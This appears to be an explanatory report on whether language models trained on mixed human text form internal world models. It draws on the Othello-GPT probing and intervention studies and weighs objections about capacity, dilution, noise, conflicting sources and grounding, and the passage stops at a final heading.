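# Do language models trained on diverse human text build world models beyond board games?

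## What the board-game experiments showed

A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text. Developers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure slightly changes the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make the token that actually followed more probable. Nothing in the procedure refers to cities, people or arguments. Researchers have long disagreed about whether a network trained this way learns surface patterns or some internal model of the things the text is about. The experiments that did most to sharpen this disagreement used lists of moves in the board game Othello instead of ordinary text.

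Commercial chatbots run on general-purpose language models, which developers train on a mixed corpus, meaning text from many sources, authors and subjects, in which any one domain is a small share. A base model has only learned to predict such text. Most developers then train it further to behave as an assistant or to solve tasks, which makes it a post-trained model. The difference matters because post-training can teach a network things that text prediction alone would not, and so can the images from which many recent systems also learn. Neither affected the original Othello networks, which learned only from move lists.

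### Reading and editing a network's internal state

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token in its input, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and then a small ordinary neural network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The numbers at any stage are called the network's activations.

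Researchers test whether a model's activations contain some fact by training a probe, a small classifier or regression that predicts the fact from the activations. To predict whether a board square is black, white or empty, a linear probe multiplies the activation vector by a matrix with three rows, one for each state, and picks the state with the highest score. Each score measures how far the vector points along a fixed direction. A non-linear probe adds a hidden layer, so it can combine features before classifying the square. Researchers evaluate both kinds of probe by their accuracy on games left out of the probe's training data.

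A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use interventions, in which they change the activations and check whether the output changes as it would have if the fact had been different. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Yetman says that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about that feature, the system can exploit the information, and the state plays a causal part in behaviour that depends on the feature. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto that someone could use only to mop up spilled milk. The map would carry information about the streets, but it wouldn't help that person find their way.

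In the debate about language models, and in this report, a "world model" is an internal representation that the network uses and from which one can recover the hidden state of whatever produced the data. It need not be able to compute future states. The phrase usually means something more demanding in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. There, it refers to a simulator that computes the next state from the current state and an action, so that the system can plan. Engineers generally build such a simulator in deliberately.

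Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned the modest meaning into a definition. Take a world *w*, such as an Othello board in mid-game, and an observation function α that turns the world into data, in this case a list of moves. The lower part of the network, *f*₁, maps the data to activations. Let φ be a simple description of the world, for instance the colour of each square. The activations contain a world model if some simple function *g*, typically a linear one, recovers that same description from them:

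φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

A match of this kind can be trivial, so the definition adds conditions. If an equally simple function could recover the description from the raw input, the network has not learned it. If such a function could recover it from the network's output, the task itself forced the information to be there, and the model does not count as "emergent". The model counts as causal only if changing it changes some aspect of the output accordingly. Good performance is not enough under this definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table of move sequences, but it seems unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game.

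### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. It starts with four discs in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on E4 and D5, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc between the new disc and another of the mover's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line. All trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. If Black opens at E3, the white disc on E4 lies between two black discs and turns black. If White then plays D3, the black disc on D4 turns white.

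The record of that game so far reads "E3, D3", and doesn't mention D4 or E4, although the discs on both have changed colour. The game is useful because the record leaves out these changes. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied, since discs never leave the board, but a disc's colour can depend on every move since it was placed, including moves at the far edge. The board is therefore a latent variable, meaning that it shaped the data but isn't stated in them, and anyone who wants to know which moves are legal next has good reason to work it out.

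In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess transcripts and inferred from its predictions that it tracked the pieces, but they did not examine the form of any internal representation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) examined the internal representations of a model trained on Othello. They trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, to predict the next move from the moves before it. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four central ones. The network started with random weights and was given no information about a board, players, colours or which squares are adjacent.

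They trained one version on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games, keeping the rest for validation, and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On games outside the training set, the top prediction of the network trained on synthetic games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for the championship network and 93.29% for an untrained one.

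Such a record might come from memorizing games. To test this, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opened with C5. C5 is one of Black's four possible first moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The network still erred only 0.02% of the time when tested on the full range of games. Yetman treats this as strong evidence against the view that the network relies on a table of stored continuations, because it had no games from a quarter of the tree to store. Li and colleagues acknowledge that different orders of play can lead to the same board, so some boards in the missing quarter could also have arisen in training. But the network receives only the list of moves, and the lists in that quarter were new.

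A linear probe trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got 20.4% of squares wrong at best, little better than the roughly 27% error on an untrained network. Probes can recover some information from an untrained network because its random weights scramble the list of moves without destroying it. A non-linear probe did far better, with an error of 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% at the same layer of an untrained network. On the championship network, which made more illegal moves, the non-linear probe's lowest error was 9.4%.

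The interventions were the more telling part. Each trial began with an unfinished game. Li and colleagues chose one square and a new state for it, black instead of white, say. They took the activation vector at the latest move and shifted it by gradient descent, in the direction that made the probe report the altered board:

*x*′ = *x* − α · ∂*L*/∂*x*

Here *x* is the vector, *L* measures how far the probe's reading is from the altered board, and α (no longer the observation function) sets the size of the step. A single edit was unlikely to last, because later layers also draw on information the edit has not changed, so the researchers repeated it at each layer from the fourth to the last. The network then completed its prediction. If the altered board allowed, for example, nine legal moves, the researchers compared them with the network's nine most probable moves and counted as errors the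 moves that appeared on only one of the two lists. The average over 1,000 trials was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without any edit.

They used the same technique to find which squares a prediction depends on, altering each square in turn and recording how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly the ones that make the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also mattered, which fits the fact that experts consider the whole board when choosing a move.

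### "Mine" and "theirs"

In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the 2022 paper did not impress her because it relied on a non-linear probe. If the activations were just a compressed copy of the move list, a sufficiently powerful non-linear probe could learn to decompress the list and work out the board, even if the model itself did not represent the board. The comparison with an untrained network does not fully rule this out, since training might make the move list easier to decompress without leading the model to represent the board.

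A follow-up study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), showed that linear probes were much more accurate when the labels were changed. It used the network that had learned from random games. Linear probes trained to classify each square as holding the current player's disc, the opponent's disc or nothing reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained to classify squares as black, white or empty.

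The model's activations encode the board linearly, but by whether each disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, rather than by colour. Suppose the activation vector points one way along some direction when square D4 holds the current player's disc, and the opposite way when it holds the opponent's. The first case means a black disc on Black's turns and a white disc on White's. A linear probe for "black" must use the same direction on every turn, so the evidence cancels out over a whole game. The probe can still separate empty squares from occupied ones, which is probably why it scored 75%. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by combining whose disc it is with whose turn it is.

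The relative description also suits the task better. The network predicts moves for both sides, and the rule for a legal move is the same for each once "mine" and "theirs" replace the colours, so one computation can work for both. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found some attention heads that use only the current player's past moves and others that use only the opponent's.

A linear representation makes the edit simple. Adding a fixed vector, the "mine" direction for a square, to the residual stream at each layer changed an opponent's disc on that square into the current player's. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc from the board. These edits required no gradient descent, and the network's predictions moved to the legal moves of the new board about as reliably as before.

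| Edit to the represented board | Wrong moves per position, no edit | Wrong moves per position, after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One square changed, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One square changed, board unreachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Disc changes owner, by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc erased, by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

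Researchers also found some of the mechanisms the network uses to represent the board. Attention heads in the first layer transmit information about which squares players have already used, and right after those heads have acted, a probe can tell empty squares from filled ones with 98.9% accuracy. The representation of who owns each filled square takes longer to form and becomes clearer from layer to layer. The network also has a linear representation of which discs the latest move flipped. This is odd, because the obvious use for it would be to update the board move by move, and a transformer with eight layers cannot work through sixty moves in sequence. It has to compute the current board some other way. Mitchell changed her mind because the linear result impressed her, and it impressed her more after she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed.

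### Is the board a by-product of the legal moves?

One early worry still applies to linear probes. In most Othello positions, the list of legal moves reveals much of the board, and any network that predicts legal moves must contain something equivalent to that list. Perhaps the probes reconstruct the board from the list, and apparent edits to the board are really edits to the list. If so, the experiments add nothing to the observation that the network plays legally. The condition of emergence in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg is meant to exclude this possibility.

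The best direct evidence against a shortcut comes from a second set of 1,000 trials, in which Li and colleagues used altered boards that could not arise in any legal game. A shortcut that links boards to move lists because they appeared together in training should fail on boards that never appeared there. The edited network was off by only 0.06 moves per position, slightly less than on ordinary boards. The edit also specifies only the state of one square, and the network works out in its remaining layers which moves become legal or illegal as a result.

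The unreachable boards weaken the worry a good deal but don't remove it, because the legality of a move in Othello depends only on the lines of discs running from its square. A board that is impossible as a whole still consists of ordinary lines, and associations between such lines and moves could carry over. Another reason to discount the worry is that the list of legal moves leaves out much of the board. A disc that no available move would trap or use as an anchor could change colour without altering the list, yet the linear probes recover nearly every square. The order in which the board and the moves appear in the network also matters. Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the complete board first becomes readable and at which layer the predicted moves first become correct. If the network reconstructed the board from the moves, the correct moves should appear first.

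In the first half of the game, the network does not get the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. From about the thirtieth move onwards it sometimes does, and this happens more often as the game goes on. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues are enough on a crowded board, because few empty squares remain and a rising share of them are legal. Edits to the board representation still work in this phase, leaving 0.11 wrong moves per position compared with 1.99 without them, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, at least one of which uses the board. Later work has found that the network's representation of the board itself depends on a large number of local rules. At least in the opening and the middle game, the idea that this representation is a by-product of predicting moves fits the evidence poorly. A direct check would be to train an equally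 simple probe on the network's output probabilities alone and see how much of the board it recovers.

### Seven architectures, and a head start that was not one

These results all came from one small network design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the largest with about seven billion weights. They trained each on Othello twice, once from scratch and once after its usual training on general text. With the full set of synthetic games, every version's top-ranked move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time, so learning to play legally evidently doesn't depend on one architecture.

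The models needed many games to learn which moves are legal. Without earlier training on text, the seven models made between 14% and 21% illegal predictions after 200,000 random games, and between 8% and 16% after two million. They learned faster from championship games. Roughly 110,000 of these brought the error down to between 3.6% and 5.7%, though the test games were also championship games. This helps explain the gap in the original experiment. The championship network of 2022 probably made more illegal moves because it had so few games to learn from, so we need not assume that expert play makes the rules harder to learn.

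The comparison between models with and without earlier training on text is more relevant to language models, and the earlier training did not consistently help. After training on 2,000 random games, GPT-2 made 74.4% illegal predictions if it had first been trained on text and 49.2% if it started from scratch. Mistral showed the opposite pattern, with 33.8% after training on text and 48.2% without. On the full championship set, earlier training on text hurt GPT-2 and BART badly and made a difference of about a point for most of the others. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge from language tasks may interfere with learning the game. However, for LLaMA-2 and Mistral they tuned only a small set of added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, and for Mistral at least they left the rest fixed, so it is hard to say what "from scratch" means for these models. Still, nothing in the figures suggests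 that training on general text gives a model a latent grasp of Othello that move lists then activate.

Yuan and Søgaard seem to overstate their case when they present their work as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and measured how closely the two then agreed, with scores between 69% and 97%. They did not train probes for the state of the board or make interventions. Networks that have processed the same move lists could agree for many reasons besides a common representation of the board. The models in this comparison had also trained on just 20,000 games each, and their predictions on random games were still illegal between 24% and 38% of the time. The study convincingly replicates the behaviour, but the evidence that models represent the board, and that this representation causally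 affects their predictions, still comes from the 2022 and 2023 studies and from similar findings in networks trained on chess, one of which also estimated the players' skill.

### From one game to everything people write

Li and colleagues left to future work the question of whether their result carried over to ordinary text. As an intermediate step, they proposed studying language models whose training data include only some game transcripts. Others have generalised further, reasoning that if a network trained to predict Othello moves forms an internal model of the board, then a network trained to predict everything people write should form a model of the world they write about.

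Othello-GPT, however, trained under very favourable conditions. Its data consisted only of Othello games, and the 20 million synthetic move lists contained no errors or conflicting versions of the rules. The hidden state was 64 squares with three possible values each. Almost every prediction depended on that state, so a more accurate representation of the board immediately led to better predictions. A model trained on a mixed corpus would have to use the same weights for a few Othello games and for recipes, court rulings and forum arguments, whose writers contradict one another and sometimes make things up. Most of that text also has no hidden state that researchers could specify as exactly as a board, which makes a world model harder to detect even where there is one.

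Researchers close to the experiments have been cautious about extending the results to large language models. Nanda has doubted how much the Othello result tells us about what language models do in practice. Mitchell accepts that Othello-GPT's internal board is causal and relevant to its task, but concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in large language models is still missing and that results from narrow domains do not supply it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who all worked on the 2022 Othello study, speculate that a general-purpose system has at most a "local" world model, which covers only certain kinds of input. Othello-GPT shows that next-token prediction can produce a model of a hidden state when a network is trained only on Othello. The claim that a general-purpose language model does the same for the world goes further, and even the local version of it requires that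 modeling a domain improve prediction enough for the network to learn it when that domain makes up a tiny part of the training text.

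## The case that mixed text would not yield world models

Neel Nanda, first author of the 2023 study that found the linear board representation, has also given a reason to doubt that a language model would build anything similar: representing a board takes a lot of space and computation. Othello-GPT uses two directions for each square, one that separates the current player's discs from the opponent's and one that separates empty squares from occupied ones. For 64 squares, that makes 128 of the residual stream's 512 dimensions, a quarter of the space, not counting intermediate results. The computation is also demanding because a transformer cannot update the board move by move and, according to Nanda, has to work it out for every position within about five layers.

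Othello-GPT has room to represent the whole board because it only has to learn which moves are legal. Nanda thinks it probably has more capacity than the task needs, where capacity is the amount of information a network of a given size can store about its training data. A language model never has enough capacity for everything in its corpus, so it might rely on a few heuristics instead. A heuristic is a local rule that predicts well in common cases without representing the whole state. In Othello, one such rule would be to guess that the next move is to an empty square next to several occupied ones. This guess would often be wrong, but the rule would take up very little capacity.

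Nanda takes Othello-GPT to show that a transformer can learn a world model. He finds it plausible that a large enough language model would learn one wherever this improved its predictions even slightly, but he considers it an empirical question whether this happens in practice. He also expects any such world model to be one circuit among many, so a suitable prompt could easily trigger a different circuit and produce an answer that contradicts it. A single mistake is therefore weak evidence that a language model lacks a world model.

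Neural networks take shortcuts when their training data allow it. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell recalls an image classifier that tended to call a skin lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in its training images of malignant lesions. She also describes a 2019 language model that seemed able to judge whether one sentence implied another, but relied on superficial cues such as how many words the two shared. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) provides more recent evidence from OLMo-2, a family of general-purpose language models. The researchers took versions with one, seven and thirteen billion weights and trained them further on artificial data that tied sentence patterns to subject areas. When a question then paired a pattern with a different subject area, the base models' scores fell by 0.41 on average, and models of every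 size were affected. A model that answers "France" where the right answer is something like "croissant" may be reacting to the sentence pattern of the question. Because the researchers deliberately built this shortcut into their data, we can't infer how often it occurs in ordinary text.

The figure of a quarter exaggerates how much of a large model's residual stream a board would take up. Many models with seven billion weights have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, of which 128 is about 3%, and a model processing a recipe can use those dimensions for something else. The weights are scarcer, since they have to hold what the model has learned about every domain at once. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that language models do model the world, but also says that simulating more of it brings diminishing returns in prediction. It predicts that a model will simulate the writer's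 immediate surroundings in some detail and more distant things more roughly. The argument from limited capacity therefore seems to predict patchy world models rather than none. It would be weaker if researchers found that a general-purpose model keeps a complete and usable record of some state that simple cues predict almost as well.

### Rare, unreliable and contradictory evidence

Othello-GPT was also trained only on Othello games, so it never had to pick the game out from other material. The objection is that in a mixed corpus, the evidence for any one domain's structure is too weak to be worth learning from. This can be described as a "signal-to-noise objection", though its proponents don't use that term. It covers at least three separate worries: dilution, noise and conflict.

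Dilution means that each domain is rare. Training minimises the average prediction error, or loss, over all tokens. If domain *i* supplies a share *p*ᵢ of the tokens (its mixing ratio) and the model's average loss on those tokens is *L*ᵢ, the total is

*L* = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ

If a domain *i* makes up a fraction *p*ᵢ of the training text, a world model that lowers the loss on that domain by Δ lowers the total loss by only *p*ᵢΔ. Othello-GPT trained only on Othello moves, so *p*ᵢ was 1. If Othello moves made up one token in a million, the same board representation would lower the total loss by a millionth as much, and the model could lower it more by using that capacity almost anywhere else. Nanda attributes GPT-4's weak chess to the same effect, since better chess would hardly have improved its predictions overall.

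Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised an early version of this worry in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a critique of large language models. They feared that social movements' new ways of describing events would be learned incompletely or "lost in the big-ness of data". They were writing about political language rather than hidden states, and part of their complaint was that the press covers some movements badly or not at all. But the same reasoning applies to any subject that takes up little of the corpus.

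A domain can make up a tiny share of a corpus and still supply many examples. The 20 million synthetic games that trained Othello-GPT contain about 1.2 billion moves, so a corpus of ten trillion tokens could include every game while devoting only 0.012% of its text to them. A larger corpus would help if the problem is too few examples, but if the problem is that other domains compete for the same capacity, a larger corpus with the same proportions would not help, though a larger network might. Researchers could test for competition by keeping the number of examples fixed, adding unrelated text and checking whether the representation survives. Experiments on mixing ratios come close to this. If the representation survived heavy dilution in a network of modest size, that would be strong evidence against the worry that mixed text prevents world models from forming.

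Web text is noisy because it includes people's mistakes, lies and fiction. Bender, Gebru and colleagues cite a count of 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from banned Reddit forums in the training data of GPT-2, an early general-purpose model.

How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose one Othello move in a hundred is a random transcription error. Each error spoils the record for every later move, because the board a reader would reconstruct is no longer the one the players had in front of them. At that error rate, only about 55% of sixty-move games would be error-free. If an error affected only its own move, the best prediction would still put nearly all the probability on the legal moves, and working out the board would be almost as useful as before. Noise should therefore do more harm when a hidden state builds up over a long text than when thousands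 of documents repeat a standalone fact. Lies and fiction are different because they are often predictable from their context, as when a reader who recognises a fairy tale expects dragons.

Even accurate text gives only weak evidence about the situation it describes. *Language Modeling with Latent Situations* (2022) tried to make a language model's stories more coherent, either by training it on more text or by adding explicit notes on the state of the scene, such as the properties of things and how they relate. Five hundred such notes helped about as much as 9,000 additional sentences of plain text. A sceptic can take this to mean that models learn about states very inefficiently from text. But 500 notes may have been enough because the model had already learned most of what it needed from earlier training on text.

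The worry about noise would be hard to defend if a model trained on deliberately corrupted records still represented the true state, and even harder if its representation were more accurate than the records.

Conflict arises when sources follow different rules. More data will not average it out, because each source may be entirely consistent. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, give an exact case. In one of their variants of Othello, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. As long as players trap one or two discs at a time, the variant and the ordinary game agree. Once somebody traps three, the same list of moves leads to two different boards, and a network trained on a mixture of both games has no single board to represent. (Small transformers trained on such mixtures nonetheless learned to predict both games almost as well as networks trained on one.)

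Andreas (2022) gives the clearest statement of the worry about ordinary text in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He points out that if the writers of a corpus hold incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to encode a belief about any proposition. He attributes the underlying complaint, that the training data come from unreliable authors without a coherent viewpoint, to Bender, Gebru and colleagues and to a 2022 paper by Weidinger and colleagues. His answer is that most individual documents are coherent, at least locally, even if the corpus is not. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that a training set contains many inconsistencies, but any one document tends to reflect its writer's consistent perspective.

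Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Each article listed ten propositions by a single author without stating the author's type. He trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one token at a time, on 10,000 of these articles. A linear probe on the network's activations after five tokens identified the author's type for new articles with 98% accuracy. When the network generated articles, 31% were consistent with the first type of author, 33% with the second, and 36% mixed the two sets as only the third type would. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state for articles by the first type, 89% of what it generated matched that type.

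So contradiction between sources does not prevent a network from learning each of them, if it can tell them apart. The sources in the artificial encyclopedia were easy to tell apart. It had three kinds of author in equal numbers, none of them careless, so the result doesn't address dilution or noise. The reply also depends on documents being tidier than real ones, since a forum thread or an encyclopedia article may have a dozen authors who disagree. The conflict worry would hold for large models only if they blended incompatible sources even when the context clearly showed which one applied. It would fail if they kept the sources apart and switched between them when a researcher edited the relevant activations.

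### Many worlds behind one text

Suppose that the corpus were large, accurate and consistent. It might still fail to settle what the world is like. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner used to give weight to this objection: any body of text could have come from a great many possible worlds, so a model that learns from text alone might need images or other input to pin down such things as how objects are arranged in space. In terms of probability, if worlds *w*₁ and *w*₂ would have produced the text equally often, then

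P(*w*₁ | text) / P(*w*₂ | text) = P(*w*₁) / P(*w*₂)

and reading the text leaves the odds between them where they were. Turner's own illustration is extravagant. Somewhere a species living on a gas giant might be training a network on invented sequences of symbols, some of which happen to look like the word "dog". Their network could end up identical to ours, though there are no dogs in their world.

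Turner also saw a flaw in this way of putting the objection. Training adjusts a language model's weights step by step, and the lasting effect of those adjustments is what matters. The model does not hold its corpus in memory and then work out which worlds are compatible with it. Lists of Othello moves give very little indication of what they describe, yet a network trained on them came to represent the board. Turner said he gave the objection slightly less weight after seeing Nanda's results. Nanda replied that the many possible worlds would share features that a model could learn, or that a model might simulate several worlds separately.

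Othello shows that text can leave some facts about the world undetermined without much harm. Mirroring the whole board, or swapping black and white throughout, leaves every list of moves unchanged and legal. No network could therefore learn from the lists which corner is at the top left or what colour the first player's discs are. A network can learn which squares lie in a line and which discs belong to the same player, and it needs only those relations to make its predictions. Probes can recover the board because researchers supply the missing labels when they train the probes.

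This narrows the objection considerably, but part of it remains. Two worlds may differ in ways that matter to people and still produce the same text, most obviously when nobody writes the differences down. If the objection is right, models trained only on text will be vague or wrong about such things, and adding images will help most there. The objection would be weaker if text-only models represented, in usable form, physical or spatial facts that are rarely stated outright in their training text.

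### Form without grounding

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argue that a system can never learn meaning from form alone, whatever the amount or quality of the text. They hold that this follows *a priori*, without any experiment. On their view, a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings, and a training corpus contains only the forms.

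A year later, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that text generated by a language model is not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world" or in any model of the reader's state of mind. It could not be, they write, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. They suggest that the output seems coherent to us because people understand one another by constantly modelling what the other person believes and intends, and do the same with a text that has no person behind it. They also mention experiments in which carefully removing spurious cues from language tests revealed that models had been relying on them. They conclude that a language model, which they call a "stochastic parrot", stitches together forms it has encountered, using information about how likely they are to combine but without any reference to meaning.

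The reason they give supports the claim about intent much better than the claim about a model of the world. Nobody shared thoughts with Othello-GPT either. It was trained only on form, as sequences of 60 arbitrary symbols, and it still acquired an internal board that it uses to predict moves. Training on form alone therefore does not rule out a world model in the modest sense that applies to Othello. This result does not affect Bender and Koller's claim about meaning, because nothing in the network connects the symbol for C4 with a square on an actual board. They also offer that claim as true *a priori*, so an experiment on activations could not refute it. The claim that there is no model of the world is empirical, and a successful intervention on a text-only language model's representation of some state would count against it.

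The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning propose a different limit in a passage that Mitchell quotes. They write that a system trained only on language will never come close to human intelligence, "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". Their claim is compatible with a good deal of internal modelling, since a system could track boards, cities and characters in a story and still fall far short of a person. A text-only system that matched people across the full range of what they can do would be a counterexample. The strongest current systems can't easily be used as one, however well they perform, because many of them have also learned from images and from reinforcement learning.

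Mitchell reports that natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 split almost evenly on the statement that some generative models trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The survey is now four years old, and it was about what such models could do in principle rather than what existing ones did. A respondent could also have agreed with the statement without believing that the models build world models, or believed that they do but denied that this amounts to understanding.

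### Playing well without knowing the whole board

The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that training a system to succeed may even remove a world model it already has. He was replying to a proposal to train a network first on legal Othello moves, so that it would model the board well, and then to add layers that learn to play well. He expected this to fail in the long run because a system that maximises reward needs only the parts of the state that affect its choices. In his example, a version of Othello has a button that wins the game on the first move, so the best possible player learns to press it and learns nothing about Othello. Chess endgame tables are a real case. They list a perfect move for every position with few pieces left and contain no chess concepts that a person could recognise, although the programs that computed them had to apply the rules.

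Branwen cited the Othello network trained on championship games as an example of this process. Nanda also mentioned that network's less accurate board representation, which Li and colleagues had measured, when he suggested that heuristics might take fewer resources than a world model.

| | Championship games | Random legal games |
|---|---|---|
| Games used for training | about 112,000 | 20 million |
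| Top prediction is an illegal move | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Lowest error of a linear probe for colour | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Lowest error of a non-linear probe | 9.4% (fourth layer) | 1.7% (seventh layer) |
| Error of a non-linear probe at the last layer | 12.4% | 4.6% |

The best non-linear probe misclassifies about six of the board's 64 squares for the championship network and about one for the other. When a network predicts an illegal move, it may therefore have learned the rules but applied them to a board it reconstructed wrongly.

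However, the comparison is a poor example of reward driving out state, because neither network was trained to win. Both learned to predict the next move in a record, and predicting an expert's move requires at least as much information about the board as predicting a legal one. The network trained on random games also had nearly 180 times as many games to learn from. Li and colleagues did not train a network on an equally small set of random games, which would have separated the effect of expert play from that of quantity. But Yuan and Søgaard's figures suggest that a simple shortage of data explains the difference.

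The rarity of legal but foolish moves in expert games, another suggested explanation, can't account for the 5%. A network that learned to treat only good moves as legal would leave out some legal moves, but its top predictions would still be legal. Expert games could, however, make some rules of chess harder to learn. A pawn that reaches the far side may become a knight, a bishop or a rook, but almost always becomes a queen, so someone who had only watched grandmasters play might need a great many games to discover the other options.

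Turner also objected to the general argument. Conclusions about what an ideal player would retain apply to training that has run to its limit, but developers stop training language models long before that because continuing would waste computing power. Many different networks can also play the same perfect strategy, some with a model of the board and some without, and the theory of optimal play does not determine which of them training will produce. Branwen accepts part of this. He expects that a large model used to control a robot would keep most of what it had learned from text, but that a smaller model trained to copy the large one at that single job would lose whatever the job did not require.

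Training a network on tens of millions of expert games could settle the matter for Othello. If probes recover the board about as accurately as they do from the network trained on random games, the shortage of data explains the difference. If they remain less accurate however many games the network sees, networks do learn less about the underlying state from skilled play, or from text produced by skilled people. Among general-purpose models, Branwen's argument applies mainly to those post-trained with rewards for completing tasks, because a base model has to predict the foolish moves in its corpus as well as the good ones.

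## The case that predicting varied text requires modelling what produced it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that predicting the next token well means you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* names Sutskever, along with the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, as experts who found it obvious that a large language model contains a small-scale model of the world. The article concludes, however, that current models seem to learn disconnected rules of thumb instead.

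What people write depends on facts about the world and about the writers that the text leaves out. The best possible prediction of the next word averages over what those facts might be, given the text so far. A network that predicts almost that well must therefore carry information equivalent to that average. Since many kinds of text depend on the same facts, a network saves capacity by representing them once instead of separately for each kind.

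### Hidden facts behind the text

Andreas describes the origin of text with a standard philosophical model of action. A writer has beliefs *B* about the world and desires *D*. Together they produce an intention *I* to communicate something, and the intention produces an utterance *U*. The probability of a given text is then a sum over everything that could have led to it:

P(*U*) = Σ P(*B*, *D*) P(*I* | *B*, *D*) P(*U* | *I*)

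Facts about the world affect a text through the writer's beliefs. A match report depends on the score because the reporter knows it. The corpus contains only utterances, and a language model learns to approximate their distribution without ever observing the writers' states of mind or the world they write about. Andreas claims that current models sometimes infer partial, approximate versions of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind a text, and that these influence what the model writes next much as a writer's own state of mind would.

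Suppose a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Very few people believe this, so the corpus contains little text to copy. To continue plausibly, a model has to predict what else such a person would believe. The network trained on Andreas's artificial encyclopedia, whose authors contradicted one another, also had to predict what each author would believe. Andreas gives product reviews as a real-world counterpart, since customers disagree about the same product but each review is usually coherent. A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

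A language model starts generating text without being committed to any kind of writer, and each word it produces narrows down who could have written the passage.

### Averaging over the possibilities

Let *z* stand for a hidden fact, such as the writer's profession. By the rules of probability,

P(next | context) = Σ P(*z* | context) P(next | context, *z*)

where the sum runs over all possible values of *z*. The first factor is how probable each value is in light of the text so far, and the second is how probable the next word would be if that value were the true one.

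Take a text that is equally likely to come from a doctor or a novelist. It contains the word "dyspnoea", the medical term for breathlessness, which the doctor is 20 times likelier to use at that point. If the other words are equally likely from both, Bayes' rule gives

P(doctor | context) = (0.5 × 20) / (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 1) = 20/21 ≈ 0.95

Suppose the text has now reached "The patient was", which the doctor would continue with "discharged" 30% of the time and the novelist 2% of the time. Without the medical term, the best prediction for "discharged" would be the plain average, 16%. With it, the prediction is 0.952 × 0.30 + 0.048 × 0.02, or about 29%. If "discharged" is the next word, the loss on that token (the negative natural logarithm of its predicted probability) falls from 1.83 to 1.25, so training rewards the adjustment. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the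 probability that the doctor wrote the text to 400/401.

The formula alone does not show that a network represents the writer. It holds for any *z*, even the colour of the writer's shoes, and a network could simply store an association between "dyspnoea" and "discharged". But if a thousand words suggest that the writer is a doctor, and a thousand others become likelier when a doctor is writing, linking each word in the first group directly to each word in the second takes a million associations. Linking them all through one internal quantity that represents "doctor" takes two thousand.

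The variety of the corpus also matters. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) illustrates this with transformers trained on tosses of biased coins. If every training sequence came from the same coin, a network would only have to learn that coin's bias. When each sequence comes from one of many coins, the best prediction depends on which coin it is, and a network can infer that only from the earlier tosses. With many coins, the networks' loss fell as a power law over the course of the sequence. A mixture of sources therefore makes it useful to infer the source, though sceptics regard the mixture as an obstacle to world models.

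### Belief states

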